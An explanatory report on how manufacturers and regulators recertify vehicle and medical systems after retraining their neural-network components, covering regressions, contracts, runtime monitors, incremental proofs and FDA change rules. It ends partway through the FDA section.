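# Recertifying systems whose learned components are updated after deployment

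## What a certificate covers and what retraining changes

Recertification means establishing that an approved product still meets its safety requirements after the manufacturer has changed it. It often comes up with products that combine a fixed part, which an authority or assessor examined once, with a part that the manufacturer trains on example data and replaces many times after sale. In a car's emergency brake, for example, the braking logic may stay the same for years while the software that finds pedestrians in the camera image changes every few weeks. Some medical devices similarly have fixed software around a model that reads scans. Each new version of the learned part raises the question of whether the original approval still covers the product.

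### What an approval covers

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. In practice, the assurance covers one configuration of hardware and software versions for a stated use. If a manufacturer changes a car's camera, or drivers take the car where nobody tested it, the assurance no longer covers the car as it is being used.

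Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to quantify these limits. An authority sets the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of inputs within which that limit must hold, such as a certain amount of glare or lens damage. A tester then samples inputs from that range and computes an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if the bound does not exceed the limit. The certificate does not cover inputs outside that range, and a material update requires a new test against the same limit and range. Levy and Perl apply the method to an emergency-braking vision system as a proof of concept, but leave certifying a real system and following one through successive updates to future work.

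Who gives the assurance, and when, depends on the product and the country. Under prior approval, an authority examines the product before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) names three routes: premarket approval for the highest-risk devices, 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and De Novo review for new kinds of device that carry less risk. For vehicles, *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (International Transport Forum, 2025) explains that some countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model, and others use self-certification. In the United States, which uses self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and the regulator acts afterward if it does not.

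Self-certification involves no third party, so it is certification only in a loose sense. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other organizations, also uses the word in this sense. It notes that carmakers voluntarily follow some of the most important safety standards, including ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, which covers harm from a function that performs inadequately though nothing is broken.

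Some newer rules call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as built around a safety case and a safety management system, the processes a company uses to control risk.

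Emergency braking with a driver at the wheel falls under older rules, such as UN Regulation No. 152 for cars. *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), a presentation by the UK Department for Transport, listed this regulation among several that require a functional-safety assessment, although UNECE has no framework for assessing AI inside a safety-critical system.

### From camera frame to brake

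The running example is a car with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Its certified core decides when to brake and sends the signal. An approver assessed this core once, and the manufacturer keeps it unchanged. The car's perception layer is a neural network that turns camera images into a description of the road, which the core acts on. The baseline version is the version of the network that the approver originally examined. Every few weeks the manufacturer retrains the network and sends an update to cars already in use.

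A close public counterpart exists. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an open-source pedestrian braking system called SMIRK, which runs only in a simulator, and published its complete safety case. A camera frame passes through it as follows:

1. The radar detects an object ahead. Ordinary code computes the time to collision, assuming that car and object keep their present motion. If the answer is under four seconds, the code calls for the latest camera frame. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, four seconds is about 78 meters of road.
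2. The frame, 752 by 480 pixels, goes to the pedestrian detector. This is a neural network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. It returns a verdict on whether the object is a pedestrian.
3. If the verdict is yes, a second learned model checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK rejects images that do not.
4. Hand-written rules apply a sanity check, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
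5. If the combined confidence is above a threshold, the brake manager applies full braking.

The code in steps 1, 4 and 5 corresponds to the certified core, and steps 2 and 3 are learned. The core can work exactly as designed and still brake when there is no obstacle, because it acts on the detector's output. If the manufacturer retrains the detector to handle dusk but leaves the step 3 model unchanged, that model may still reject dusk images as unfamiliar.

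Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. In the first, the system misses a pedestrian, and the driver may still brake in time. In the second, which they call ghost braking, the car brakes hard for no reason, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A model that reads scans can likewise miss findings or raise false alarms. The team turned the hazards into measurable requirements: 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 meters, at most 7% missed within 50 meters, and at most 0.1% false detections per image. In 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, the detector must also miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame.

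All these figures hold only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. It excludes low evening sun, so a manufacturer that wanted the system to work at dusk would have to widen the ODD as well as retrain the detector. Widening the ODD matters to an approver at least as much as the retraining.

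### Why manufacturers retrain

The most obvious reason to retrain is a newly found error. Levy and Perl describe a developer who fails the test at certain angles of glare and retrains on those angles. Surroundings also change, as new kinds of scooter appear or a city alters its crossings, and the images cars record become less like those in the training set. A new camera can be a reason too, since a network trained on one camera's images may do worse on another's. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists sensor replacement, recalibration, newly discovered hazards and expanded operating domains among the events that can make a deployment claim lapse "without an obvious failure".

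Leaving the model unchanged is therefore not necessarily the safe choice. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, argues that even if a fixed model is tested exhaustively before release, it will either degrade unsafely or need people to step in as conditions change. A pedestrian detector learns from labeled images rather than by trial and error, but it faces the same drift.

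### What retraining changes

When an engineer patches conventional software, for example by correcting the formula for time to collision, reviewers can read the changed lines, find every function that uses the result, and rerun the tests for those functions. Patches do cause unexpected problems, for instance through timing or shared memory, but engineers have established ways of looking for them. Levy and Perl list source-code review, control-flow analysis and formal proof as the methods behind the aviation and medical software standards, and note that all of them require code that a person can inspect and interpret. In a neural network, by contrast, the relevant behavior is spread across the learned parameters. Tambon and colleagues therefore conclude that a specification, which used to cover only the code, must now also cover the data and the training process.

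Training works by lowering one number, the loss, which averages the model's errors over all the training images. At each step the training program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and then shifts all of them together:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the full list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of those calculated responses, and η sets the size of the step. When the manufacturer adds a batch of low-sun images, the loss changes and all 7.5 million parameters may change. No separate part of the network handles low sun. The same parameters help process images of a child at noon and a road worker in the rain, so the output for those images can change even though nobody intended it. A developer can keep some layers fixed, but the parameters that do change generally contribute to the output for every image.

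Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how large the effect can be. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and the same training data, which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Both scored 78.3%, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one model with the other gives wrong answers on 5.2% of images that the old model got right. Engineers call such cases regressions, and Yan and colleagues call them negative flips. Positive flips are old mistakes that the new model corrects. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

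new error rate = old error rate + negative flip rate − positive flip rate

An accuracy score shows only the net result. In another of their experiments, the error rate rose from 30.24% to 30.29% between two training runs, while 6.44% of the images were regressions. The second model must therefore have corrected about 6.39% of the images, which almost cancelled out the regressions. Regressions also occurred when the researchers replaced AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, with a modern one. The error rate fell significantly, but about 3% of the images were regressions.

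These figures come from classifying single photographs, and they do not carry over directly to braking. A car processes a stream of frames, and SMIRK's five-frame requirement tolerates one miss, so some flips would do no harm. On the other hand, the two classifiers were trained on identical data, whereas a manufacturer usually retrains because it has new data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds the same pattern when data is added, with the model trained on the larger set being more accurate overall but failing on cases that the old one handled. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports regressions in language models after even the slightest changes to training.

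Developers can reduce regressions. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model, weighted toward images the old model had classified correctly, and regressions fell from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no change in the error rate. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Fujitsu that suppressed regressions for one chosen class of car images by customizing the objective of a repair technique. The paper still calls regressions hard to control, because the data determine how the model changes. A manufacturer therefore has to measure how many regressions remain.

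### Locked models and models that learn in use

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes between putting a new model into service through offline maintenance and updating the system while it operates. Offline maintenance suits a locked model, whose parameters change only when the manufacturer releases a new version. The pedestrian detector in the running example is locked, even if the manufacturer releases new versions often. A continuously learning model adjusts its own parameters using data collected on the road, so two cars that were identical when they left the factory may differ a month later.

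Existing rules mostly address locked models. According to minutes quoted in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a working party held that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union added that such software would have to be frozen and tested first. Delseny and colleagues limited their white paper to models that finish learning before they enter service, which they called a reasonable first step towards certification.

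The International Transport Forum warns that AI code may rewrite itself after approval and so invalidate the certificate. It argues that even a part that does not change, such as automated braking, falls outside the scope of the original certification if it works with evolving hazard-detection code. A locked model changes only when a new version is released, so the same difficulty arises only at known times. Between releases, the approver can identify the version in every car, test it, and compare it with the previous one.

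In *AdaptAV* (2026), a car uploads its live camera stream to the cloud, where a large and accurate model guides the retraining of the small one on board. Because the updates are continuous, an approver might never have a single finished version to examine. *Position* favors continual learning because fixed models become outdated, but releasing a new locked model every few weeks addresses much of that concern. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises particular care with systems that learn during use, since field data can improve performance while weakening constraints that engineers had already validated.

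### What an approver has to settle at each update

Recertification should start by identifying everything that changed, because a retrained detector may also come with new training data, a different confidence threshold, another camera or a wider ODD. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, with targeted regression tests if the change is minor and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system if it affects core behavior or exposure to hazards.

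After a retrain, the approver has to decide which of the old evidence still applies. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid. SMIRK's safety case has 34 separate items, even though it covers only one pedestrian on an empty road. Its system description, ODD and calculated braking distances would still hold if the car and its intended use were unchanged. The training records and test results apply only to the old parameters. Whole-system tests are harder to classify, because they exercised the unchanged core together with a detector that is no longer in the car.

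That sorting determines what new evidence the update needs. A better average score will not be enough, because an average can hide many regressions. The approver may want results for particular groups of cases, such as those involving children or dusk, and a direct comparison with the old version. It may also matter whether the design limits the damage from a wrong verdict, for example through a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the learned one during operation.

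The rules also do not always make clear who decides whether an update is significant enough to need recertification. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, recommends that AI software updates should not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. Whoever judges what counts as significant has much of the control over the update. Often that will be the manufacturer, which has the data and sees the new model first. The authorities are not well placed to check its judgment. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a working group on the subject, notes that they and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such systems.

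## Certifying the parts or the whole system

When a manufacturer retrains a pedestrian detector, the approver can limit the new assessment to the detector or extend it to the whole car. Under modular certification, the approver checks the new detector against the requirements at its interface with the braking logic and keeps the earlier evidence about everything else. Under whole-system certification, the approver examines the detector, the braking logic, the driver and the road together, because harm can arise from how they interact. The choice matters a lot when updates arrive every few weeks, because a team can rerun a detector on stored images overnight but needs much longer to repeat braking tests with a complete car.

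### The modular case

Much of the theory of modular certification comes from aviation, where the same equipment often goes into several aircraft. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, noted that authorities certified each airplane as a whole, even when its software closely resembled software in an earlier one. Suppliers could avoid much of the repeated work if they could certify a function once and then show only that it fitted each new aircraft. The question had become pressing because manufacturers were moving functions from separate computers onto shared ones.

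Rushby illustrates the problem with Concorde's tires. Engineers normally consider how a tire carries weight, sheds water and gives off heat, but none of this reveals that a disintegrating tire can penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing. That hazard depends on the aircraft's design, so an engineer can find it only by examining the tire and aircraft together. Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. He defended a narrower version for software, in which engineers certify each function for a given aircraft using only assumptions about the other functions.

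This version requires partitioning, in which the shared computer stops a failed function from overwriting another function's data or blocking its computations. A failed function can then do damage only by supplying wrong data or doing its own job badly. Each function also needs a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Because certification must cover failures as well as normal operation, Rushby added guarantees for abnormal conditions. For example, thrust reverser software may use data from the engine controller, but it must behave safely if the data stops or becomes corrupt. Engineers must also rule out what Rushby calls a domino effect, in which one function's failure degrades a second, which then makes the first worse.

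A contract for the running example might look like this. The detector's normal guarantees come from SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier. The clauses about failures are illustrative.

| | Detector | Braking core |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Clear daylight, a rural single-lane road, and a camera calibrated as it was for the baseline version | A verdict or a fault signal for every frame |
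| Guarantees in normal operation | At most one miss in five consecutive frames, in 99% of such runs; at most 0.1% false detections per image | Full braking when confidence passes the threshold |
| Guarantees when something fails | A fault signal, never a report of an empty road | No braking on a missing verdict, and a warning to the driver |

The evidence about the core depends on this contract rather than on a particular network, so it remains valid if the manufacturer shows that a retrained network fulfills the same contract under the same assumptions. An update that extends the system's use to dusk violates one of those assumptions, so the manufacturer has to rewrite the contract and check the core against the new one.

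Reasoning about contracts can be circular, since each component's guarantees may depend on the other's. Rushby warns that such reasoning can be unsound, and points to a proof rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan that avoids the problem. Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. For example, the core should keep running on a timer rather than wait for a verdict that may never arrive.

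Industry has adopted parts of this approach. Rushby's 2003 slides, *Modular Certification Research Activities*, mention US aviation guidance that was then formalizing the reuse of certification arguments for software components. In one avionics process for incremental certification, engineers start from the changes they expect and draw the boundaries of the safety argument around the parts likely to change, so that each change affects as little of the argument as possible.

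The automotive standard ISO 26262 similarly lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed without a particular car in mind. The supplier records its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker has to confirm that they hold. A related example is Red Hat's in-vehicle operating system, a version of Linux. According to Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025), it was certified as "capable for use in ASIL B applications". ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level, and the levels run from A, the lowest, to D. The carmaker still has to show that its own use of the operating system is safe.

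### Runtime monitors

With a runtime monitor, the safety argument no longer depends only on the learned component. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally operates the system, and a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified controller before the system reaches a state it could not recover from. In a doer/checker design, the doer proposes an action and the checker blocks it if it breaks a safety rule. Aviation engineers call a similar approach runtime assurance and use it for functions that are too complex to verify by the usual methods. A manufacturer can retrain the complex component and keep the evidence about the simple one, as long as the simple component does not rely on the complex component's output.

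Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for arguments of this kind for the UK's defence science laboratory. Their monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behavior, along with recovery actions. A developer who uses the template must also justify the claim that the guards are together sufficient. Formal methods may help here. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarizes an expert seminar held at Dagstuhl, Germany, in April 2024. The participants thought formal modeling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, but they saw a role for formal modeling in specifying monitors and safety wrappers.

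Pedestrian detection is hard to monitor. A checker that receives only the detector's output can flag a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames or appears to be flying. To detect someone the detector never reported, it needs its own sensor, and the two sensors may fail in the same situations. The safe action is also not obvious, because ghost braking (braking for an obstacle that isn't there) is itself a hazard. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is also a monitor, but it is a learned model, so it needs new evidence of its own whenever the manufacturer retrains it.

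### The whole-system case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (2020) that software does harm only through what it controls, so the same program can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Her example is the inertial reference software in the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe there but led to an explosion when it was reused in Ariane 5. Leveson concludes that engineers cannot show that each component is safe in isolation and then infer that the whole system is safe. They can usually work in the other direction, from the hazards of the system down to the behavior of its components.

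Leveson also holds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not from software that fails to meet its requirements. If so, a contract offers limited protection, because a detector can satisfy every clause while the car still hits someone. For example, the contract might cover only people on foot, and tests against it would never reveal that it omits a person on an electric scooter.

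This claim rests on Leveson's experience with hundreds of accident reports, most of which presumably involved conventional software. Unlike such software, a learned detector regularly gets individual cases wrong even when the requirement is sound. Breaches of the contract may therefore cause a larger share of the harm than in the accidents Leveson studied, though flawed requirements would still cause some of it.

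Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, observe that almost all accidents happen after a change in the system or its surroundings. They also argue that software links components in unexpected ways, which undermines risk calculations that treat component failures as independent.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google describe machine learning's version of this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They call it entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so if the distribution of one input changes, the model may come to use all the others differently. Changes to training settings and data selection can have the same effect.

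Entanglement can also cross the boundary between components. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that had adapted to the errors in a poorly calibrated input signal. When someone corrects the signal without notice, the model suddenly behaves differently. In the braking example, suppose the old detector was right nine times out of ten when it reported a confidence of 0.6, and engineers set the core's threshold at 0.6 for that reason. A better-calibrated detector reports 0.6 when it is right six times out of ten. The unchanged core now brakes on much weaker evidence, and ghost braking becomes more common. A contract could have prevented this, but only if somebody had thought to specify in it what the scores mean.

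Sculley and colleagues also mention "undeclared consumers," systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's developers. If the car's headlight control also reads the pedestrian detector's output, an update that is safe for braking may disrupt the headlights. The paper recommends access restrictions for this reason. It also notes that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behavior in code. This is a serious difficulty for contracts, because a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" can be tested only as a statistic over a chosen set of images. The paper draws on experience with commercial software and does not measure how often entanglement causes failures.

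In medicine, the system includes the people who use the device. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from the FDA. Software analyzes a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and alerts a physician when the patient is about to become unstable. The manufacturer retrains it. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but the alert now comes 15 minutes before the onset of instability. Staff who see no sign of trouble when the alert sounds may begin to distrust it. This improvement to the model may therefore make the alert less useful, and tests of the model alone could not show whether it does.

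The mechanism in this example is hypothetical, but Gerke and colleagues cite a real case in which good software did not lead to better care. A study of computer-aided detection in mammography found that physicians performed no better with it, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. SMIRK's hazard analysis likewise relies on the driver to brake when the emergency braking system misses a pedestrian. If updates make the system more dependable, drivers may pay less attention, which would make a miss more dangerous than it was under the baseline version.

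Engineers can also draw the boundary of the safety assessment in the wrong place from the start. Under ISO 26262, they rate a malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often situations arise in which it would be dangerous, and how easily the driver can control it. Functions with low combined ratings get no ASIL, only the label QM (quality management). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common belief that QM components are irrelevant to safety.

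The case study is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In the scenario analysed, the perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers hands-off driving there. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and collides with something. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this scenario QM, partly because the situation is rare. With the next higher exposure rating, it would have been ASIL A. The SOTIF analysis used the same severity and controllability ratings, and since both were above zero, it required further assessment of the remaining risk.

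Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, present a worked analysis, not accident data, and assume for the example that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. Their case still shows how a team could leave a retrained perception component out of its safety review because of a label alone. To fix the hazard, they derive new requirements for that component, including a confidence score that triggers a driver alert and controlled deceleration if it falls below 0.80. The whole-system analysis therefore produces something much like a contract.

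### How an update changes the risk

Simple arithmetic helps to show where each side is right. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car ought to brake, and call this an encounter. If the contract is adequate, harm can occur only if the detector breaks it or the core fails even though the contract holds. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ P(detector breaks its contract) + P(core fails though the contract holds)

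If, for illustration, the detector's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the core's is 1 in 10 million, the bound is their sum, 0.0010001, and the detector accounts for 99.99% of it. If retraining doubles the detector's failures, the bound nearly doubles, to 0.0020001, although the core is unchanged. Making the core ten times more reliable would have lowered the original bound by less than 0.01%. The actual rate of harm may be lower than the bound, since the driver may brake in time, but the core's certificate provides very little information about the risk after an update.

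Leveson's objection concerns whether the contract is adequate. If it is not, the formula needs a third term for harm that occurs even when the detector and the core both meet the contract. Component tests cannot estimate this term, because the harm comes from whatever the contract leaves out, but tests of the whole car can reveal some of that harm.

The manufacturer can reduce the largest term by adding a radar channel that can trigger braking without the camera. SMIRK instead requires both radar and camera to respond before the car brakes, which reduces ghost braking but means that a miss by either sensor prevents braking. With a separate radar channel, the car fails to brake only if both sensors miss, but the radar's false alarms also cause braking.

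Suppose the radar misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If its misses are fully independent of the camera's, both fail in 1 of 100,000 encounters. Now suppose that a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the radar, such as a parked van that hides the pedestrian until the last moment. The probability that both miss becomes:

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.01 = 0.000109

This is about 1.1 in 10,000, or 11 times the rate under independence. The shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it, so the radar's miss rate in other situations now has little effect on the total.

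Retraining changes which pedestrians the camera misses, so it can alter the overlap even if the radar stays the same. The table compares the old detector with two possible updates, per million encounters.

| Camera version | Camera misses | Misses with a cause shared with the radar | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 100 | 109 |
| Update A | 500 | 100 | 104 |
| Update B | 550 | 150 | 154 |

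Update A corrects 500 camera misses in low sun, nearly all of which the radar already caught. This halves the camera's misses but reduces the encounters that both sensors miss by less than 5%. An approver who still assumed that the radar also misses a tenth of what the camera misses would calculate about 55 joint misses, roughly half the true number.

Update B makes the same corrections but introduces 50 new misses among partly hidden pedestrians, whom the radar misses too. The camera is 45% better, yet the car fails to brake 41% more often. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model can make a system less accurate if its remaining errors correlate more strongly with those of other components. The regressions Yan and colleagues measured in image classifiers suggest that new misses are a realistic concern even when average accuracy improves.

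After each retrain, the manufacturer therefore has to run the new detector on encounters for which it also has radar data, and count those that both the detector and the radar miss. If the radar has not changed, the manufacturer can reuse the old radar recordings, but it still has to redo the count. Even with the old detector, only about one encounter in 10,000 would be a joint miss, so a modest test set would contain too few to say much about the overlap.

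### When a proof survives retraining

Tests estimate how often a network fails, whereas a formal proof can rule out a certain kind of failure for every input in a defined set. Retraining invalidates such a proof, but engineers can sometimes reuse much of it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which the old result still applies.

The property to prove is that every input in the set D produces an output in the safe set. A network computes its output in layers, so the verifier first finds a set S₁ that contains everything the first layer can produce from D. It then finds a set S₂ that contains everything the second layer can produce from S₁, and so on. If the last set lies inside the safe set, the property holds. These sets usually contain more than the values the network reaches, so the network can change somewhat and its values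 can still stay inside them.

After retraining, the verifier keeps the old sets and checks the new layers against them:

1. The new first layer must map D into S₁.
2. Each later layer must map the old set before it into the old set after it.
3. The new last layer must map the set before it into the safe set.

If all the checks succeed, the property holds for the new network. Each check involves a single layer, so it is far easier than the original problem, and the checks can run in parallel. If one layer fails, the verifier widens that layer's set and looks for a later layer that brings the values back within the old bounds. In the worst case, the verifier can reuse nothing and has to start again.

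A related method covers new inputs to an unchanged network by using a limit on how fast the output can change relative to the input. In one of the paper's examples, this limit is 100, the proven outputs lie between 1 and 8, and any output from −10 to 10 is safe. If every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, the output can shift by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. The new outputs therefore stay between −1 and 10, which is within the safe range, so no further proof is needed.

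Cheng and Yan tried the approach on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track, using a network that picks the next waypoint from a camera image. They fine-tuned the network four times, and the property still held each time. Checking the new versions took 4% to 38% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. However, they kept the convolutional layers, which do the early image processing, fixed and verified only the layers after them. They did this largely because the available tools were limited. The proof covered a range of the network's internal values, not the images themselves. These conditions would not hold for a manufacturer that retrains the whole detector, as in the running example.

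Other methods reuse less. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) deals with verifiers that split a problem into many cases. Its method stores the tree of splits from the old proof and uses it to guide a new proof for an updated network with the same architecture. The verifier still has to prove every case again, but it spends less time deciding how to split the problem. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) changes the retraining. Its method attaches a certificate to the network for each verified property and adds training steps that make the property likely to still hold afterward. A safety argument needs more certainty than that, so the manufacturer would still have to check the result.

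The networks in this research remain much smaller than a pedestrian detector such as SMIRK's, which has 191 layers. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* describes verification as possible for small to medium-sized networks. More recent work also addresses easier forms of reuse. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses intermediate results across related questions about the same network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study reuse for different changes to the same image. They tested its limits on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons each and found that the benefit varied widely and sometimes disappeared. Their improved method was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing one.

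Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, and larger proofs would not solve that problem. A verifier can show that small changes in brightness do not alter the detector's output on a given image, but without such a formula it cannot show that the detector finds every pedestrian. Troubitsyna and colleagues likewise call it an open challenge to connect requirements about objects with a network that processes pixels. For now, a proof can support some clauses of a detector's contract, but the miss rate has to be measured by testing.

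### End-to-end driving models

Contracts depend on a point where one component passes defined information to another. An end-to-end driving model may have no such point. A single network takes in sensor data and produces a driving plan or steering and braking commands, and its developers train all of it together. Some of its internal values may correspond to a pedestrian, but nobody specified which ones, and retraining can change what they represent. Some models also output a list of detected objects, but the driving commands need not depend on that list, so testing it may reveal little about how the car will behave.

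The two terms of the earlier formula then merge into one. Each update can change both what the car perceives and how it responds, so there is no unchanged braking logic to which old evidence could apply. The manufacturer has to measure the failure rate of the complete driving function after every retrain. Verification does not restore the lost interface between perception and response. Cheng and Yan's small car also goes directly from image to waypoint, and a proof can show that the waypoint stays within set bounds, but not that it is on the road.

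Developers may accept these drawbacks because a jointly trained system can perform better. The experts at Dagstuhl expected modular or layered designs to be easier to explain than "black box" systems. They regarded balancing explainability with end-to-end performance as an unsolved problem.

One interface survives retraining, at the point where the model's commands reach the brakes and steering. A separately assured checker with its own radar could override the model there. Its contract would be about the car's movement, for example that the car must always be able to stop before reaching an obstacle. The evidence for the checker could then stay valid after the model is retrained, but the manufacturer would still have to measure how often the new model and the checker fail together.

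### Which measurements would decide a case

Both sides make concessions. Besides giving up the general form of modular certification, Rushby accepts that contracts become impractical when components depend on one another in strong or complex ways. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, identifies growing interaction and integration as the main source of new difficulties. Gerke and colleagues concede that today's regulators lack the expertise and resources for a full system approach, which might even require separate approval for each hospital. They propose more modest steps instead, such as user training, studies of how staff react to a device, and monitoring in use. They also accept that if a device involved no people, a regulator could approve an update by retesting it on a reference set of patients.

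Engineers can reasonably analyze the whole system to find its hazards and write the contract, then use the contract to limit what they repeat after each update. The remaining disagreement is about how often they must reanalyze the whole system, and a manufacturer can gather evidence on that for its own product.

Recertification should begin by measuring the contract in the unit the core relies on. Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements of at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The component computes at least five confidence scores per second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counted as a classification, the first requirement would allow at least 1,800 mistakes in that time, while the second allows one. For emergency braking, the useful figure is missed pedestrians per encounter rather than misses per frame.

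When the design relies on a second channel, the number of cases that both channels miss matters more than either channel's own score. If an update changes when the car warns or brakes, the manufacturer also needs to observe how drivers respond, because tests of the detector don't measure that.

The most direct evidence comes from running component tests and whole-car tests side by side over several updates. For each failure of the whole car, engineers would check whether the component tests had already found a contract breach that explains it. If the component tests had done so every time, the manufacturer has some grounds for testing only the detector after the next minor retrain, though a few updates without unexplained failures are weak evidence about rare ones. If the car fails while both components meet their contracts, the contracts are missing a clause. The manufacturer then has to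 add it and test the whole car again, because other clauses may be missing too.

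## Deciding whether an update needs new approval

After testing a retrained model, a manufacturer must decide whether it needs a regulator's approval before releasing the new version. In most regimes the manufacturer makes this decision itself, and the regulator sees the reasoning only if it asks. The legal tests differ in what they compare the new version with, and in how likely an effect on safety has to be before the manufacturer must seek approval.

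Two hypothetical retrainings illustrate the differences. In the first, a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector because it misses too many people in low sun. The camera, the confidence threshold and the braking logic stay the same. In the second, a manufacturer retrains software that marks suspected lung nodules on chest X-rays, using images from a newer scanner. Sensitivity, the share of nodules the software finds, rises from 90% to 93%. Specificity, the share of healthy scans it leaves unmarked, falls from 88% to 87%.

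### US medical devices

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires the manufacturer of a device with 510(k) clearance to submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The same requirement applies to most devices that entered the market through De Novo review. For devices with premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39(a) generally requires the manufacturer to obtain approval of a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. That rule omits the word "significantly", so it covers smaller changes.

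The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the agency applies the standard for requiring a new 510(k). The guidance is not binding and does not cover devices with premarket approval. The standard applies to changes that improve a device as well as those that make it worse. If a manufacturer retrains a model to improve clinical outcomes significantly, or to reduce a known risk, it will probably need a new 510(k). Good test results do not remove that need, because the standard is based on what the change could do. But if the results are unexpected, a manufacturer that had decided against a submission must reconsider.

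The manufacturer has to compare the new version with the one in its most recent 510(k), not with the previous release. Suppose it releases six updates, each lowering sensitivity by half a percentage point. The sixth version is then three points below the one the FDA cleared, and the manufacturer has to assess that full difference. If it makes several changes at once, it must assess them separately and together.

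The FDA's flowchart then puts four questions to the manufacturer:

1. Is the only purpose of the change to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification of the cleared version?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm?
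4. Could it significantly affect clinical functionality or performance that relates directly to the intended use?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the manufacturer usually only has to document the change. A yes to the third or fourth usually means it has to submit a new 510(k).

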